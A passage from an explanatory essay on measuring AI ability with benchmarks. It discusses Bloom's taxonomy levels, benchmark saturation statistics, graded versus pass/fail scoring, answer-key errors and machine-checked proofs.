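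In Zhang and colleagues' example of a Create question, a teacher develops a new curriculum, and the model has to name the role of a teacher that this illustrates. The model doesn't have to create anything itself.

A multiple-choice test also cannot show whether Create is harder to mark than Remember, because its answer key is fixed in advance. Lee and colleagues had expert panels decide which answer was the most culturally appropriate and innovative. If two experts disagree about which of four plans for a Hakka art exhibition is the most original, they have to settle it before the test begins.

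Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their format restricts what models can produce and may underestimate their creative potential. The format could also overestimate that potential if a model is better at judging plans than at writing them. The only way to find out is to have models write the plans and people judge them, which brings back the disagreement that the format avoided.

### Rating demands instead of levels

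In these studies, a question's difficulty seems to depend on how obscure the facts are, how many steps the solution takes, how much there is to read and how much the answer options reveal. A single scale from Remember to Create cannot distinguish these factors. The main alternative rates each one separately.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025) sets out 18 scales of this kind. Some cover types of reasoning, some cover fields of knowledge, and a few cover features such as how hard an answer is to guess. Each scale has a rubric that a language model uses to rate how much a question demands. The researchers rated questions from 63 tasks this way and compared the ratings with the results of 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it starts to fail more often than it succeeds. One can predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly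 by comparing the question's demands with the model's abilities.

Two questions about a dense loaf can both be at Bloom's Analyze level. One comes with a ten-line baker's log, and the fault is too little yeast. The other comes with a 300-line log, and the fault lies in an unusual rye starter. Bloom's levels give no reason to expect different scores, but demand scales predict that the second question is harder, and for which models. A model that loses track of long texts will struggle with the log, while one that reads well but knows little about rye will struggle with the starter.

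The same approach helps explain the Hakka results. Retrieval supplies facts, so it should help most on questions that require an obscure fact and little else. With retrieval, scores rose by 23 points at Remember but only 2 at Create. Understand started slightly higher than Create and still gained 10 points, so a lack of room to improve doesn't explain the difference. Remember moved from the hardest level to nearly the easiest, a change no one would expect from Bloom's order alone.

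In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, the demand ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods based only on the questions' text, especially on unfamiliar tasks. Bloom's levels cannot predict this, since they give every question at a level the same label. The scales also suit tests that are close to saturation. Two models that both score 98 per cent on an easy test may have different abilities, and the scales show which demands a harder test would need to tell them apart, although someone still has to write that test.

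The scales also have the labelling problem, because a language model assigns the ratings and may misjudge what a question requires, just as it may misjudge a Bloom level. Estimating a model's abilities from the results also requires knowing which answers were right. An answer key provides this for some questions, but for an open-ended task such as the exhibition plan, people would first have to agree on what counts as success.

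## Sixty benchmarks compared: what predicts saturation

Scores sorted by Bloom's levels show where models lose marks, but not how long a test can distinguish between good models. Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 benchmarks to find which features are associated with keeping or losing this ability. Their sample is a natural place to check whether higher-level tests saturate sooner.

### How the study worked

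The researchers began with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard (a public table of models' scores). A search of highly cited papers added only two more. The researchers then added kinds of benchmark that were scarce, such as multilingual ones.

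The 60 benchmarks are therefore not a random sample. Developers are unlikely to pay for weeks of expert marking with every new model, so the five-report rule probably excludes many tests that are hard to run.

A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, number of questions, answer format, languages, method of construction and known faults, along with the scores of its top five models. A second person reviewed each entry. The team then tested six hypotheses about which benchmarks saturate faster.

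### The saturation index

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise in their scores. With the two scores written as fractions, s1 and s5, and n for the number of questions, the calculation is:

standard error of the gap = √[(s1 × (1 − s1) + s5 × (1 − s5)) / √n]

R = (s1 − s5) / standard error of the gap

S = exp(−R²)

If the top five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. The researchers call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. An S of 0.7 means the gap is only about 0.6 of a standard error.

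The textbook formula divides by n. The researchers used √n instead because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and they did not want size to dominate the results. Two invented tests show how the index works.

| | Large test | Small test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (n) | 10,000 | 400 |
| √n | 100 | 20 |
| Best and fifth-best scores | 0.92 and 0.90 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.10 |
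| Standard error of the gap | 0.040 | 0.157 |
| R | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| S | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The gap on the small test is five times as wide, but S is only a little lower because the noise is about four times as large. If the small test's top five were 2 points apart, as on the large test, its S would be about 0.98.

Tests that experts mark by hand are often smaller still. If a test has 25 projects and the models' scores centre on 50 per cent, the best model could lead the fifth by 18 points and S would still be above 0.7. Even with the textbook formula, a lead of 8 points would not bring S below 0.7. The calculation also leaves out grader disagreement, which adds more noise. Akhtar and colleagues accept that scores from judges need a different estimate of uncertainty.

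*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, is a real test of about this size. It has 25 tasks in each of two settings, and models attempt each task eight times. A language model marks part of the work against a rubric and gives partial credit. In the setting with several turns of conversation, the differences between models were all inconclusive. Using a different model as the marker changed which model had the highest average score in that setting, and the new leader was ahead by only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

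Tests of Create are often small, and that alone may make them saturate early.

### Bunched scores below full marks

The index cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models have similar scores well below the real ceiling. It uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling, so the best model counts as having reached the ceiling even if it gets half the questions wrong.

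The table shows five of the study's benchmarks. Its last column applies the textbook formula, with n in place of √n, to the same published figures.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Gap, in points | S | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Mixed, with regular updates | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Below 0.01 |
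| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions in many fields | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.01 |

On MATH-500 the top five models all scored between 98 and 99.2 per cent, which left little room for a better model to score higher. On LiveBench the top five all scored around 79 per cent, so a better model could still beat them clearly, as it could on the writing benchmarks where scores have stalled below full marks. These scores come from 2025 models such as o3 and Grok 4, and newer models have probably changed the results, especially on the tests that were hardest then.

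Switching to the textbook formula hardly changes the order of the five benchmarks, but most of them get a different saturation rating. Akhtar and colleagues found that the two versions also ranked all 60 benchmarks similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18 per cent kept the same rating on a five-level scale from very low to very high. Using n can only lower S, so fewer benchmarks would count as saturated. The study is better evidence about which kinds of benchmark are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

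### What predicted saturation

With √n in the formula, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. The results for the six hypotheses follow.

| Expected to saturate faster | Number compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests than private ones | 56 and 4 | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests than multilingual ones | 44 and 16 | More saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
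| Synthetic or partly synthetic tests than human-written ones | Not stated | Expert-made tests did better than others of similar age; synthetic tests also did well, but were recent |
| Closed answer formats than open-ended ones | 28 and 31 | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests than newer, less used ones | All 60 | Slightly more saturated with age; no clear link to citations after allowing for age |
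| Tests built from templates than others | 14 and 46 | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

The effect of age is less clear than the study's summary suggests. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than 60 months old, and the trend was not statistically significant. But in a regression that estimated the effects of all the recorded properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

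The result for the number of questions follows partly from how S is defined. The formula includes n, so adding questions lowers S even if every model's score stays the same. Large tests do have the advantage of more precise scores, but their lower S doesn't show that models take longer to master them.

The lack of a difference between public and private tests is weak evidence, since only four were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. The comparison of answer formats is stronger, but with 28 benchmarks in one group and 31 in the other, saturation rates would have to differ by about 25 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for open-ended tests.

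The 40 benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also about 20 months older. The faults included contamination, wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and other defects. The study therefore can't show how much contamination contributes to saturation. Leaked questions may have pushed the scores together, or researchers may just have had longer to find faults in the older tests.

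Expert construction is the most promising of the safeguards. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles presented as text, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, were still unsaturated after years of use. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its mathematical model, a question is best at separating the top models when its difficulty is close to their ability, and is worse at it if the question has leaked. As models improve, the easy questions stop being useful, and replacing them requires experts who can write harder ones.

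Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of such questions rises ever more steeply with difficulty, but their model does not distinguish between kinds of thinking. In the model, a question about an obscure fact is as useful as one that needs subtle analysis if both are equally difficult and equally well hidden.

### Looking for Bloom's levels in the data

Akhtar and colleagues recorded answer format but not cognitive level, and format is a poor substitute. A multiple-choice question about an unfamiliar experiment can require analysis, while "What is the capital of Mongolia?" requires only recall, even when the model must write out the answer. The finding that closed and open-ended tests saturate at similar rates is therefore weak evidence about how Bloom's levels affect saturation.

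One way to add the levels is to borrow labels from Huber and Niklaus, who sorted benchmark tasks for a different purpose. Eight of the 60 benchmarks also appear in their work. Two of these, AGIEval and BIG-Bench Hard, are collections that span several levels, which leaves six with a single label.

| Benchmark | Task | Human label | Labels from four language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Answer questions about a paragraph | Understand | Remember (4) |
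| Winogrande | Fill a gap in a sentence using common sense | Understand | Understand (4) |
| GSM8K | Solve school arithmetic problems | Apply | Apply (4) |
| HumanEval | Write a function from a description | Apply | Apply (3), Create (1) |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | Analyze | Analyze (2), Apply (2) |
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | Analyze | Apply (4) |

Six benchmarks are far too few to establish a trend, and people labeled none of them Evaluate or Create. The two they labeled Analyze, MATH and GPQA, were both highly saturated. MATH-500, a subset of MATH, had an S of 0.92, and GPQA's S is about 0.80, calculated from the scores and question count that Akhtar and colleagues list. But all four language models labeled MATH as Apply, so its Analyze label is uncertain.

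HumanEval is the closest to a Create test in the overlap. The model writes a new function, and a program checks whether it works. Akhtar and colleagues cite it as having saturated rapidly. If writing a short function counts as creation, a creative task can saturate quickly when it is easy enough and can be checked automatically.

Zhang and colleagues provide a second set of labels, for individual questions. Their collection includes about eight of the 60 benchmarks, among them MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam. These benchmarks have hardly any Create questions, but the labels are still useful because MMLU mixes levels even within a subject. Huber and Niklaus note that one biology question may need only a remembered fact while the next requires reasoning about a complicated scenario.

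This mixture would allow a fairer comparison. Someone could take equal numbers of MMLU questions from each level and calculate S separately for each group. The questions all came out at the same time in the same format, so age and format could not explain a difference in S, but difficulty could unless the groups were matched on that too.

### When pass or fail hides the difference

Saturation can also come from the scoring rule. Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most of these benchmarks record each attempt as a pass or a fail. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) argues that pass-or-fail scoring accounts for much of the saturation.

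Dong and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants try to get the best score they can on an optimisation problem. They scored existing results from 145 models in several ways. They then counted how many statistically distinct groups the top ten models formed, and calculated a version of S that compares models task by task.

| Scoring rule | Distinct groups in the top ten | S |
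|---|---|---|
| Official contest performance | 3 | 0.07 |
| Pass for matching the median human | 1 | 1.00 |
| Partial credit up to the median human, none above | 1 | 0.93 |
| Credit that continues above the median human | 3 | 0.03 |

Under pass/fail scoring, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten could not be told apart. Yet nearly half of all attempts beat the median human, some by much more than others. Partial credit for weaker attempts did not help separate the top models, because the missing information was how far attempts exceeded the pass mark.

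In the graded score that Dong and colleagues propose, a weak human entry earns 0, the median human earns 1, and equal multiples of the raw score earn equal credit:

credit = log(score / weak entry) / log(median / weak entry)

Suppose a weak entry scores 100 points and the median human scores 200. A model with 200 points gets a credit of 1, one with 400 gets 2 and one with 800 gets 3, whereas a pass/fail rule would give all three the same mark. Credit cannot fall below 0, and it is capped at 3 so that a single task cannot dominate the average.

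The obvious alternative to graded credit is a higher pass mark. When Dong and colleagues required models to match the contest winner, the top ten newer models split into two groups, but 89 per cent of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every problem. Graded credit widened the range of ability the test could measure, whereas the higher pass mark moved it.

Devising a new program for an ALE-Bench contest is arguably a Create task, and the contest's open-ended scale keeps the best models' scores apart. Huber and Niklaus saw the lack of a highest possible score as an obstacle to measuring Create. It isn't an obstacle in ALE-Bench because a computer can calculate the score, so nobody has to judge how creative the program is.

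Graded credit helped less on other benchmarks. On MLE-bench, where agents enter data-science competitions, pass/fail scoring already separated the top models well, with an S of 0.10. Graded credit raised S to 0.73 because a few extreme results made the models harder to tell apart. On AlgoTune, which tests making programs faster, graded credit lowered S only from 0.63 to 0.58. ALE-Bench officially uses graded scores, so the most striking case of pass/fail saturation comes from Dong and colleagues' rescoring of it.

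Dong and colleagues found a more direct example in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which does use pass/fail scoring. In 18 of its 89 tasks, the test program measures a quantity such as running time, compares it with a threshold and then discards it. They reran 13 of these tasks with four models and kept the measurements. Three of the models had the same number of passes. In one task, speeding up a financial calculation, every attempt by these three models passed, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times faster and the other two only 1.3 times. With three attempts per task, the evidence for an overall ranking of the three was borderline.

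The other 71 tasks have no such number to recover, nor do any of the 30 tasks the researchers sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a program-repair benchmark. Work that people mark against a rubric, such as a business report, usually lacks one too.

The way a model reaches a correct answer may still reveal something about its ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) collected questions that the three strongest models of an earlier half-year had all answered correctly. A language model read pairs of correct solutions to these questions and compared the models that produced them. The study used these comparisons to predict how well newer models would do on harder questions. The average squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as able as the average earlier one.

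But the method was unreliable when a new kind of model appeared. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics and science, the comparisons did no better than the simple assumption in four of ten historical tests.

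## Obscure facts and new proofs: recall that stays hard, creation that can be checked

Differences in age, size and format among the 60 benchmarks would have hidden any modest effect of Bloom's levels. This section looks more closely at two kinds of test over several years. One measures recall, at the bottom of the scale, and the other measures mathematics, which now extends to discovering new proofs, at the top.

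### Recall tests that builders keep hard

MMLU tests reasoning as well as recall, but it shows how quickly scores can rise on a test that was not designed to defeat models. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in 2020 in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Its multiple-choice questions cover 57 academic subjects, and many come from practice examinations. The largest version of GPT-3 got 44 per cent right, and GPT-4 reached 86 per cent in 2023. A harder successor, MMLU-Pro, has ten options per question instead of four. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, now lists MMLU-Pro among its legacy evaluations in *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

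Test builders can postpone saturation by keeping only questions that current models get wrong. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, did this for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. The question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second person then answered each question independently, and the team dropped it if the two people disagreed. The best model at release, o1-preview, got 42.7 per cent right. Marking was easy, and when the researchers checked 300 answers that a model had marked, they disagreed with only two of the marks.

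Haas, Yona and colleagues cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They removed near-duplicates (119 questions concerned the founding dates of Colombian municipalities) and questions with doubtful answers. Cleaning the test made it easier, so they also discarded questions that three leading models had all answered correctly. The last such step removed 73 questions and lowered the score of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 58.4 to 55.6. Google's researchers also filtered for difficulty in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), even though they started from topics that interested many users and required every answer to be supported by Wikipedia.

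Selection therefore partly explains the low scores on these tests, and it may not affect all models equally. GPT-4o, one of the three models that Haas and colleagues used as a filter, scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one. Two Claude 4 models, whose predecessor was also in the filter, scored about 4 points lower, but o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher.

Scores have still kept rising. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1 per cent accuracy on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models answered from memory. Haas and colleagues had already found that models with tools such as web search performed nearly perfectly, so the questions are hard almost entirely because models aren't allowed to look up the answers. Retrieval similarly made the hardest level of the Hakka test nearly the easiest.

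Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall without tools, using 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. On an earlier version, the best accuracy rose from 57 per cent, for GPT-5.5, to 67 per cent, for Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026 the company removed saturated questions, and Fable 5.1 now leads with 68 per cent, two points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Leaks don't seem to explain these results, since scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

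The best models still differ in pure recall, but they differ more in what they do when they don't know the answer. The test's net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, against 46 for Fable 5.1. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 gets about 68 per cent of the questions right and about 22 per cent wrong. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon then imply that it gets about 59 per cent right and about 5 per cent wrong. Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers should be penalised.

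Willingness to guess also distorts plain accuracy. In Haas and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4 got 19 per cent of all questions right and GPT-5 got 51 per cent, but each was right on 54 per cent of the questions it attempted. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, reports in *SimpleQA Verified* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 per cent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2 per cent. In August 2026 the group began telling models that wrong guesses carried no penalty. Refusals fell from an average of 15 per cent to under 1 per cent, and it retired the older scores.

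A model may guess wrong even when it has stored the fact. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion of what models store and what they can retrieve. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the tested facts, but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. A test at the Remember level can therefore also measure how well a model retrieves what it has stored, much as Pintrich described for people.

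### From under 2 per cent to 94

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. A program checks the model's final answer. When *FrontierMath* (Glazer et al., 2024) introduced the benchmark, leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems.

Early progress was hard to judge. A comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* contrasts OpenAI's figure of 32 per cent for o3-mini with Epoch AI's figure of 11 per cent, so the testing conditions evidently mattered a great deal. By the time of GPT-5, 57 per cent of the problems had been solved at least once by one of the models Epoch AI had tested. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimates that all those models, even run repeatedly, would solve less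 than 70 per cent.

Newer models soon passed that mark. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, reports that models had reached 94 per cent by September. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters but had predicted only 32 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's score on a corrected Tier 4 as 97.6 per cent, and the other models' scores as between 73 and 88. About 41 problems remain in Tier 4 after the corrections, so Astra apparently missed one.

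OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, but the results of an earlier OpenAI model don't support the suspicion of leaks. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not.

### When the answer key is wrong

Part of the rise on FrontierMath came from repairs to the test. In May 2026 a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed across all four tiers. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* adds that the repairs raised scores but left the models' ranking broadly similar. A model can rarely match a wrong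 answer key except by luck, so the estimated limit of 70 per cent may have been due to errors in the key as much as to the models' ability.

Expert review had missed most of these errors, although a second mathematician had checked each problem blind. According to the online reference site systems-analysis.ru, a further check of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions.

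Other tests have similar faults. Gema and colleagues rechecked MMLU questions by hand in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) and estimated that about 6.5 per cent contained an error.

| Test | Kind of question | Faults that checks found |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Obscure short facts | About 3 per cent of questions |
| MMLU | Academic multiple choice | About 6.5 per cent of questions |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | 14.6 per cent of problems needed edits |
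| FrontierMath | Advanced and research-level mathematics | 42 per cent of problems |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 46 per cent needed revision, and another 28 per cent remain uncertain |

Faults seem to become more common as questions require more expertise, probably because fewer people can check the questions. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since an edit may fix only the wording and some auditors checked more thoroughly than others. Correcting the faults in Humanity's Last Exam raised eight models' scores by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions that had contained errors.

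A question's difficulty for models doesn't make its answer key unreliable. The best models of the day did badly on SimpleQA, yet it has the cleanest key in the table, because anyone with the right web page can check an answer. Even recall is hard to mark when web pages conflict. Wei and colleagues found reputable sites that gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Haas and colleagues dropped 145 of their remaining 1,218 questions when they dealt with ambiguous questions and conflicting sources.

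Hard problems also cause trouble for graders that have an answer key. On Omni-MATH, two model graders only had to compare each answer with the reference, but they disagreed more often as the problems got harder. The choice of grader changed the ranking of the tested models. In a sample of disagreements on sound questions, human reviewers found that the grader built for the benchmark was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

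The best models can now give correct answers where the answer key is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tests models on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49. The researchers had first marked several of its answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. When a model this reliable disagrees with the key, someone has to redo the calculation to find out which is wrong.

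### Proofs that need no answer key

An unsolved problem has no answer key, but mathematicians can often check a solution far more easily than they can find one. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around this difference. Its problems require a model to construct an object with certain properties, and a short program checks the result.

One problem requires a square table of numbers with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and a rank of at most 3, meaning that every row is a combination of the same three or fewer rows. One solution puts (i − j)² in row i and column j. This equals i² − 2ij + j², and each of the three terms adds at most 1 to the rank. Finding the formula takes some invention, but a few lines of code can check any table a model proposes.

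The best model in the original tests solved 60 per cent of the 121 problems. Mechanical checking wasn't perfect, and the researchers later dropped five problems and corrected the checking program for five others. But the problems are Create tasks, and nobody had to judge how good the answers were.

Mathematicians can write a full proof in Lean, a language precise enough for a program to check every step. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof that a computer had checked in Lean. The New York Times described the result in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the logic problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of short conditions, grows exponentially with the number of values. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*,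 based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found with no human input.

In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In December Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* reported that AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer had checked the main theorems.

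Finding such proofs belongs at Create, but once a computer has checked a proof, graders have no reason to disagree about whether it is valid. Bloom and colleagues foresaw this in 1956, when they worried about how to grade creative work but made an exception for mathematical discovery.

A proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. People still have to check that the statement and its definitions express the intended theorem, and that nobody had proved it before.

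The checker can't measure importance either. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The previous bound was 240. Lean would accept a proof for 239 as readily as one for 186, although mathematicians would presumably find it less interesting.

Epoch AI met this difficulty when it built a benchmark of unsolved problems. *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that Epoch AI sorts the problems by significance based on the opinions of mathematicians, mainly those on its editorial board. Even when the checking program accepts a solution, Epoch AI updates its main chart only after a mathematician has confirmed that the solution is correct.

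How much insight a proof gives is also a matter of judgement. Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's. A long proof and a short one can be equally valid in Lean, but a reader may understand far more from the short one.

### A ceiling on reliability

Checkability thus explains these cases better than cognitive level does. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a more general theory, in which each task has a "reliability ceiling" that no model can exceed:

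R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Suppose someone asks which bread to serve with soup, and they are equally likely to want any of eight breads. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and each halving of the possibilities removes one bit.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| X | The prompt, which is all the model sees | The request for a bread to go with soup |
| Y | The output that the person wants | One of the eight breads |
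| H(Y) | Uncertainty about the output before seeing the prompt | 3 bits, for eight breads |
| I(X;Y) | The amount of uncertainty that the prompt removes | 1 bit, if four of the breads go with soup |
| R* | The share of the uncertainty that the prompt removes | 1/3 |

However clever the model, it cannot extract more information about Y than the prompt contains. Majumdar splits the shortfall into two parts:

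1 − R* = δr + δu

The first part, δr, is uncertainty that more context would remove. If the person forgot to mention a nut allergy that rules out two of the four breads, δr is 1/3. The second part, δu, is subjective uncertainty. If the choice between the last two breads depends on a taste that nobody could specify in advance, δu is also 1/3, and even a model with all the relevant facts has a ceiling of 2/3.

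According to Majumdar, formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code have a ceiling of 1. Factual questions and medical diagnosis can reach 1 with enough context, but creative writing cannot. The theory therefore gives a new proof and a new poem different ceilings, although both belong to Bloom's Create level.

Recall fits the theory less neatly. Majumdar treats missing world knowledge as missing context, which matches the near-perfect scores on SimpleQA when models can search. But a question about who won an award has only one answer even without added context. Google's models improved from about 55 to 72 per cent without any extra context, so they had lacked stored knowledge, not information in the prompt.

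A bigger problem is that R* measures how predictable an output is, not how good it can be. Nobody can predict the exact story a skilled author will write, but the author may still write good ones reliably. Majumdar deals with this for code by treating programs as equivalent if they pass the same tests. If we treated stories as equivalent if a panel would admire them, writing might have a high ceiling too.

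For empirical evidence, Majumdar compares benchmarks in code, mathematics, question answering and writing, using the saturation index and data of Akhtar and colleagues plus seven writing benchmarks such as WritingBench and POEMetric. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had top scores close to full marks. All but one of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most had top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar takes this as a sign of context that nobody can supply.

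Harsh grading would produce the same pattern. If a judge never gives a story more than 8 out of 10, the best models will bunch together at 80 per cent, even if readers agree completely about which stories are best. Noisy grading would also keep average marks below the maximum and make the models harder to tell apart.

Judges could test these explanations by marking stories from accomplished human writers alongside the models' stories, without knowing who wrote which. If the writers score 95, the models have room to improve. If the writers also stop at 80, the limit lies in the task or the marking. The judges could mark the same stories again some weeks later, and any disagreements between them that recur would probably reflect taste rather than random noise.

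The saturation index also biases the comparison. It treats every score as a percentage of right answers, which varies most by chance near 50 per cent and least near 100. On a 500-item test where the best and fifth-best models are 4 points apart, the index is 0.54 if they score 99 and 95, but 0.90 if they score 80 and 76. Marks on a graded scale usually vary less than right-or-wrong answers with the same average, so the formula probably exaggerates saturation on writing benchmarks.

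Scores can also stall for reasons that later models overcome. FrontierMath scores seemed to have a limit below 70 per cent until better models and a better answer key raised them to 94 per cent.

### What is easy to check may be easy to learn

Jason Wei, the first author of the SimpleQA paper, explains AI's rapid progress in mathematics differently. In the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success, so each attempt has to be checked. Training works best if people agree on what counts as a good solution and if checking is fast, scalable and low in noise. It also helps if the check can rank solutions rather than just pass or fail them.

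If Wei is right, tests that can be checked mechanically will tend to saturate sooner because models really master the skill. Scores on writing tests may stay low and unreliable because neither the people who train a model nor those who test it can easily tell good work from bad.

Easy checking is not enough for models to master a skill. SimpleQA answers are very easy to check, but models without search still got many of the questions wrong while they were mastering research-level mathematics. One likely reason is that a model can use a method of proof on many problems, but learning one fact, such as when a Colombian town was founded, doesn't help it recall another.

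## Program repair: how leaked test material affects each level

Program repair is useful for studying how contamination lowers the level of thinking a score reflects. A program's tests show whether a repair works, and researchers can rewrite a known bug into several versions that differ more and more from the one a model may have seen.

### Three kinds of leak

Training data may include exact answers to test questions, close variants, or many other questions of the same type. The effect of each kind of leak depends on the task.

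| What leaks | Recall: in which year did a certain town first fix the price of bread? | Application: how much water do 800 g of flour need? | Creation: devise a bread that uses up porridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact answer | The model repeats the year | The model repeats "560 g" without calculating | The model repeats a published recipe |
| A close variant | The model still has to retrieve the same fact | The model copies the steps with new numbers, or gives the old answer | The model swaps oats for rice and keeps the method |
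| Practice on the type | Other towns' dates hardly help | The calculation becomes routine | The model learns how recipes work, as bakers do |

Unlike other questions, a recall question requires the model to have seen the fact somewhere. If the model learned the year from the test's answer key rather than a legitimate source such as a town history, its score is a worse guide to how many other dates it knows, but it is still remembering. A leaked answer to the flour question turns an Apply task into a Remember task, and a leaked recipe does the same to a Create task. Leaks can therefore change what a test measures more at the top of Bloom's scale than at the bottom, even if they add fewer points to the score there.

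Practice can also lower the level of skill a problem tests, according to Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. A model that has seen three school arithmetic problems may have to reason its way through a fourth. After 10,000, it may only need to apply a familiar pattern, which they compare to muscle memory. This is an intuition, not a measurement, and a teacher would call the same process learning. The score misleads only when people take it as evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar problems.

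### One bug at four levels

*BloomAPR* (Ma, Shin and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds 217 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real Java bugs, at four of Bloom's levels. The current version, from 2026, tests two repair systems, ChatRepair and CigaR, with six language models each. Both systems ask the model for a patch, run the tests and ask again if the patch fails.

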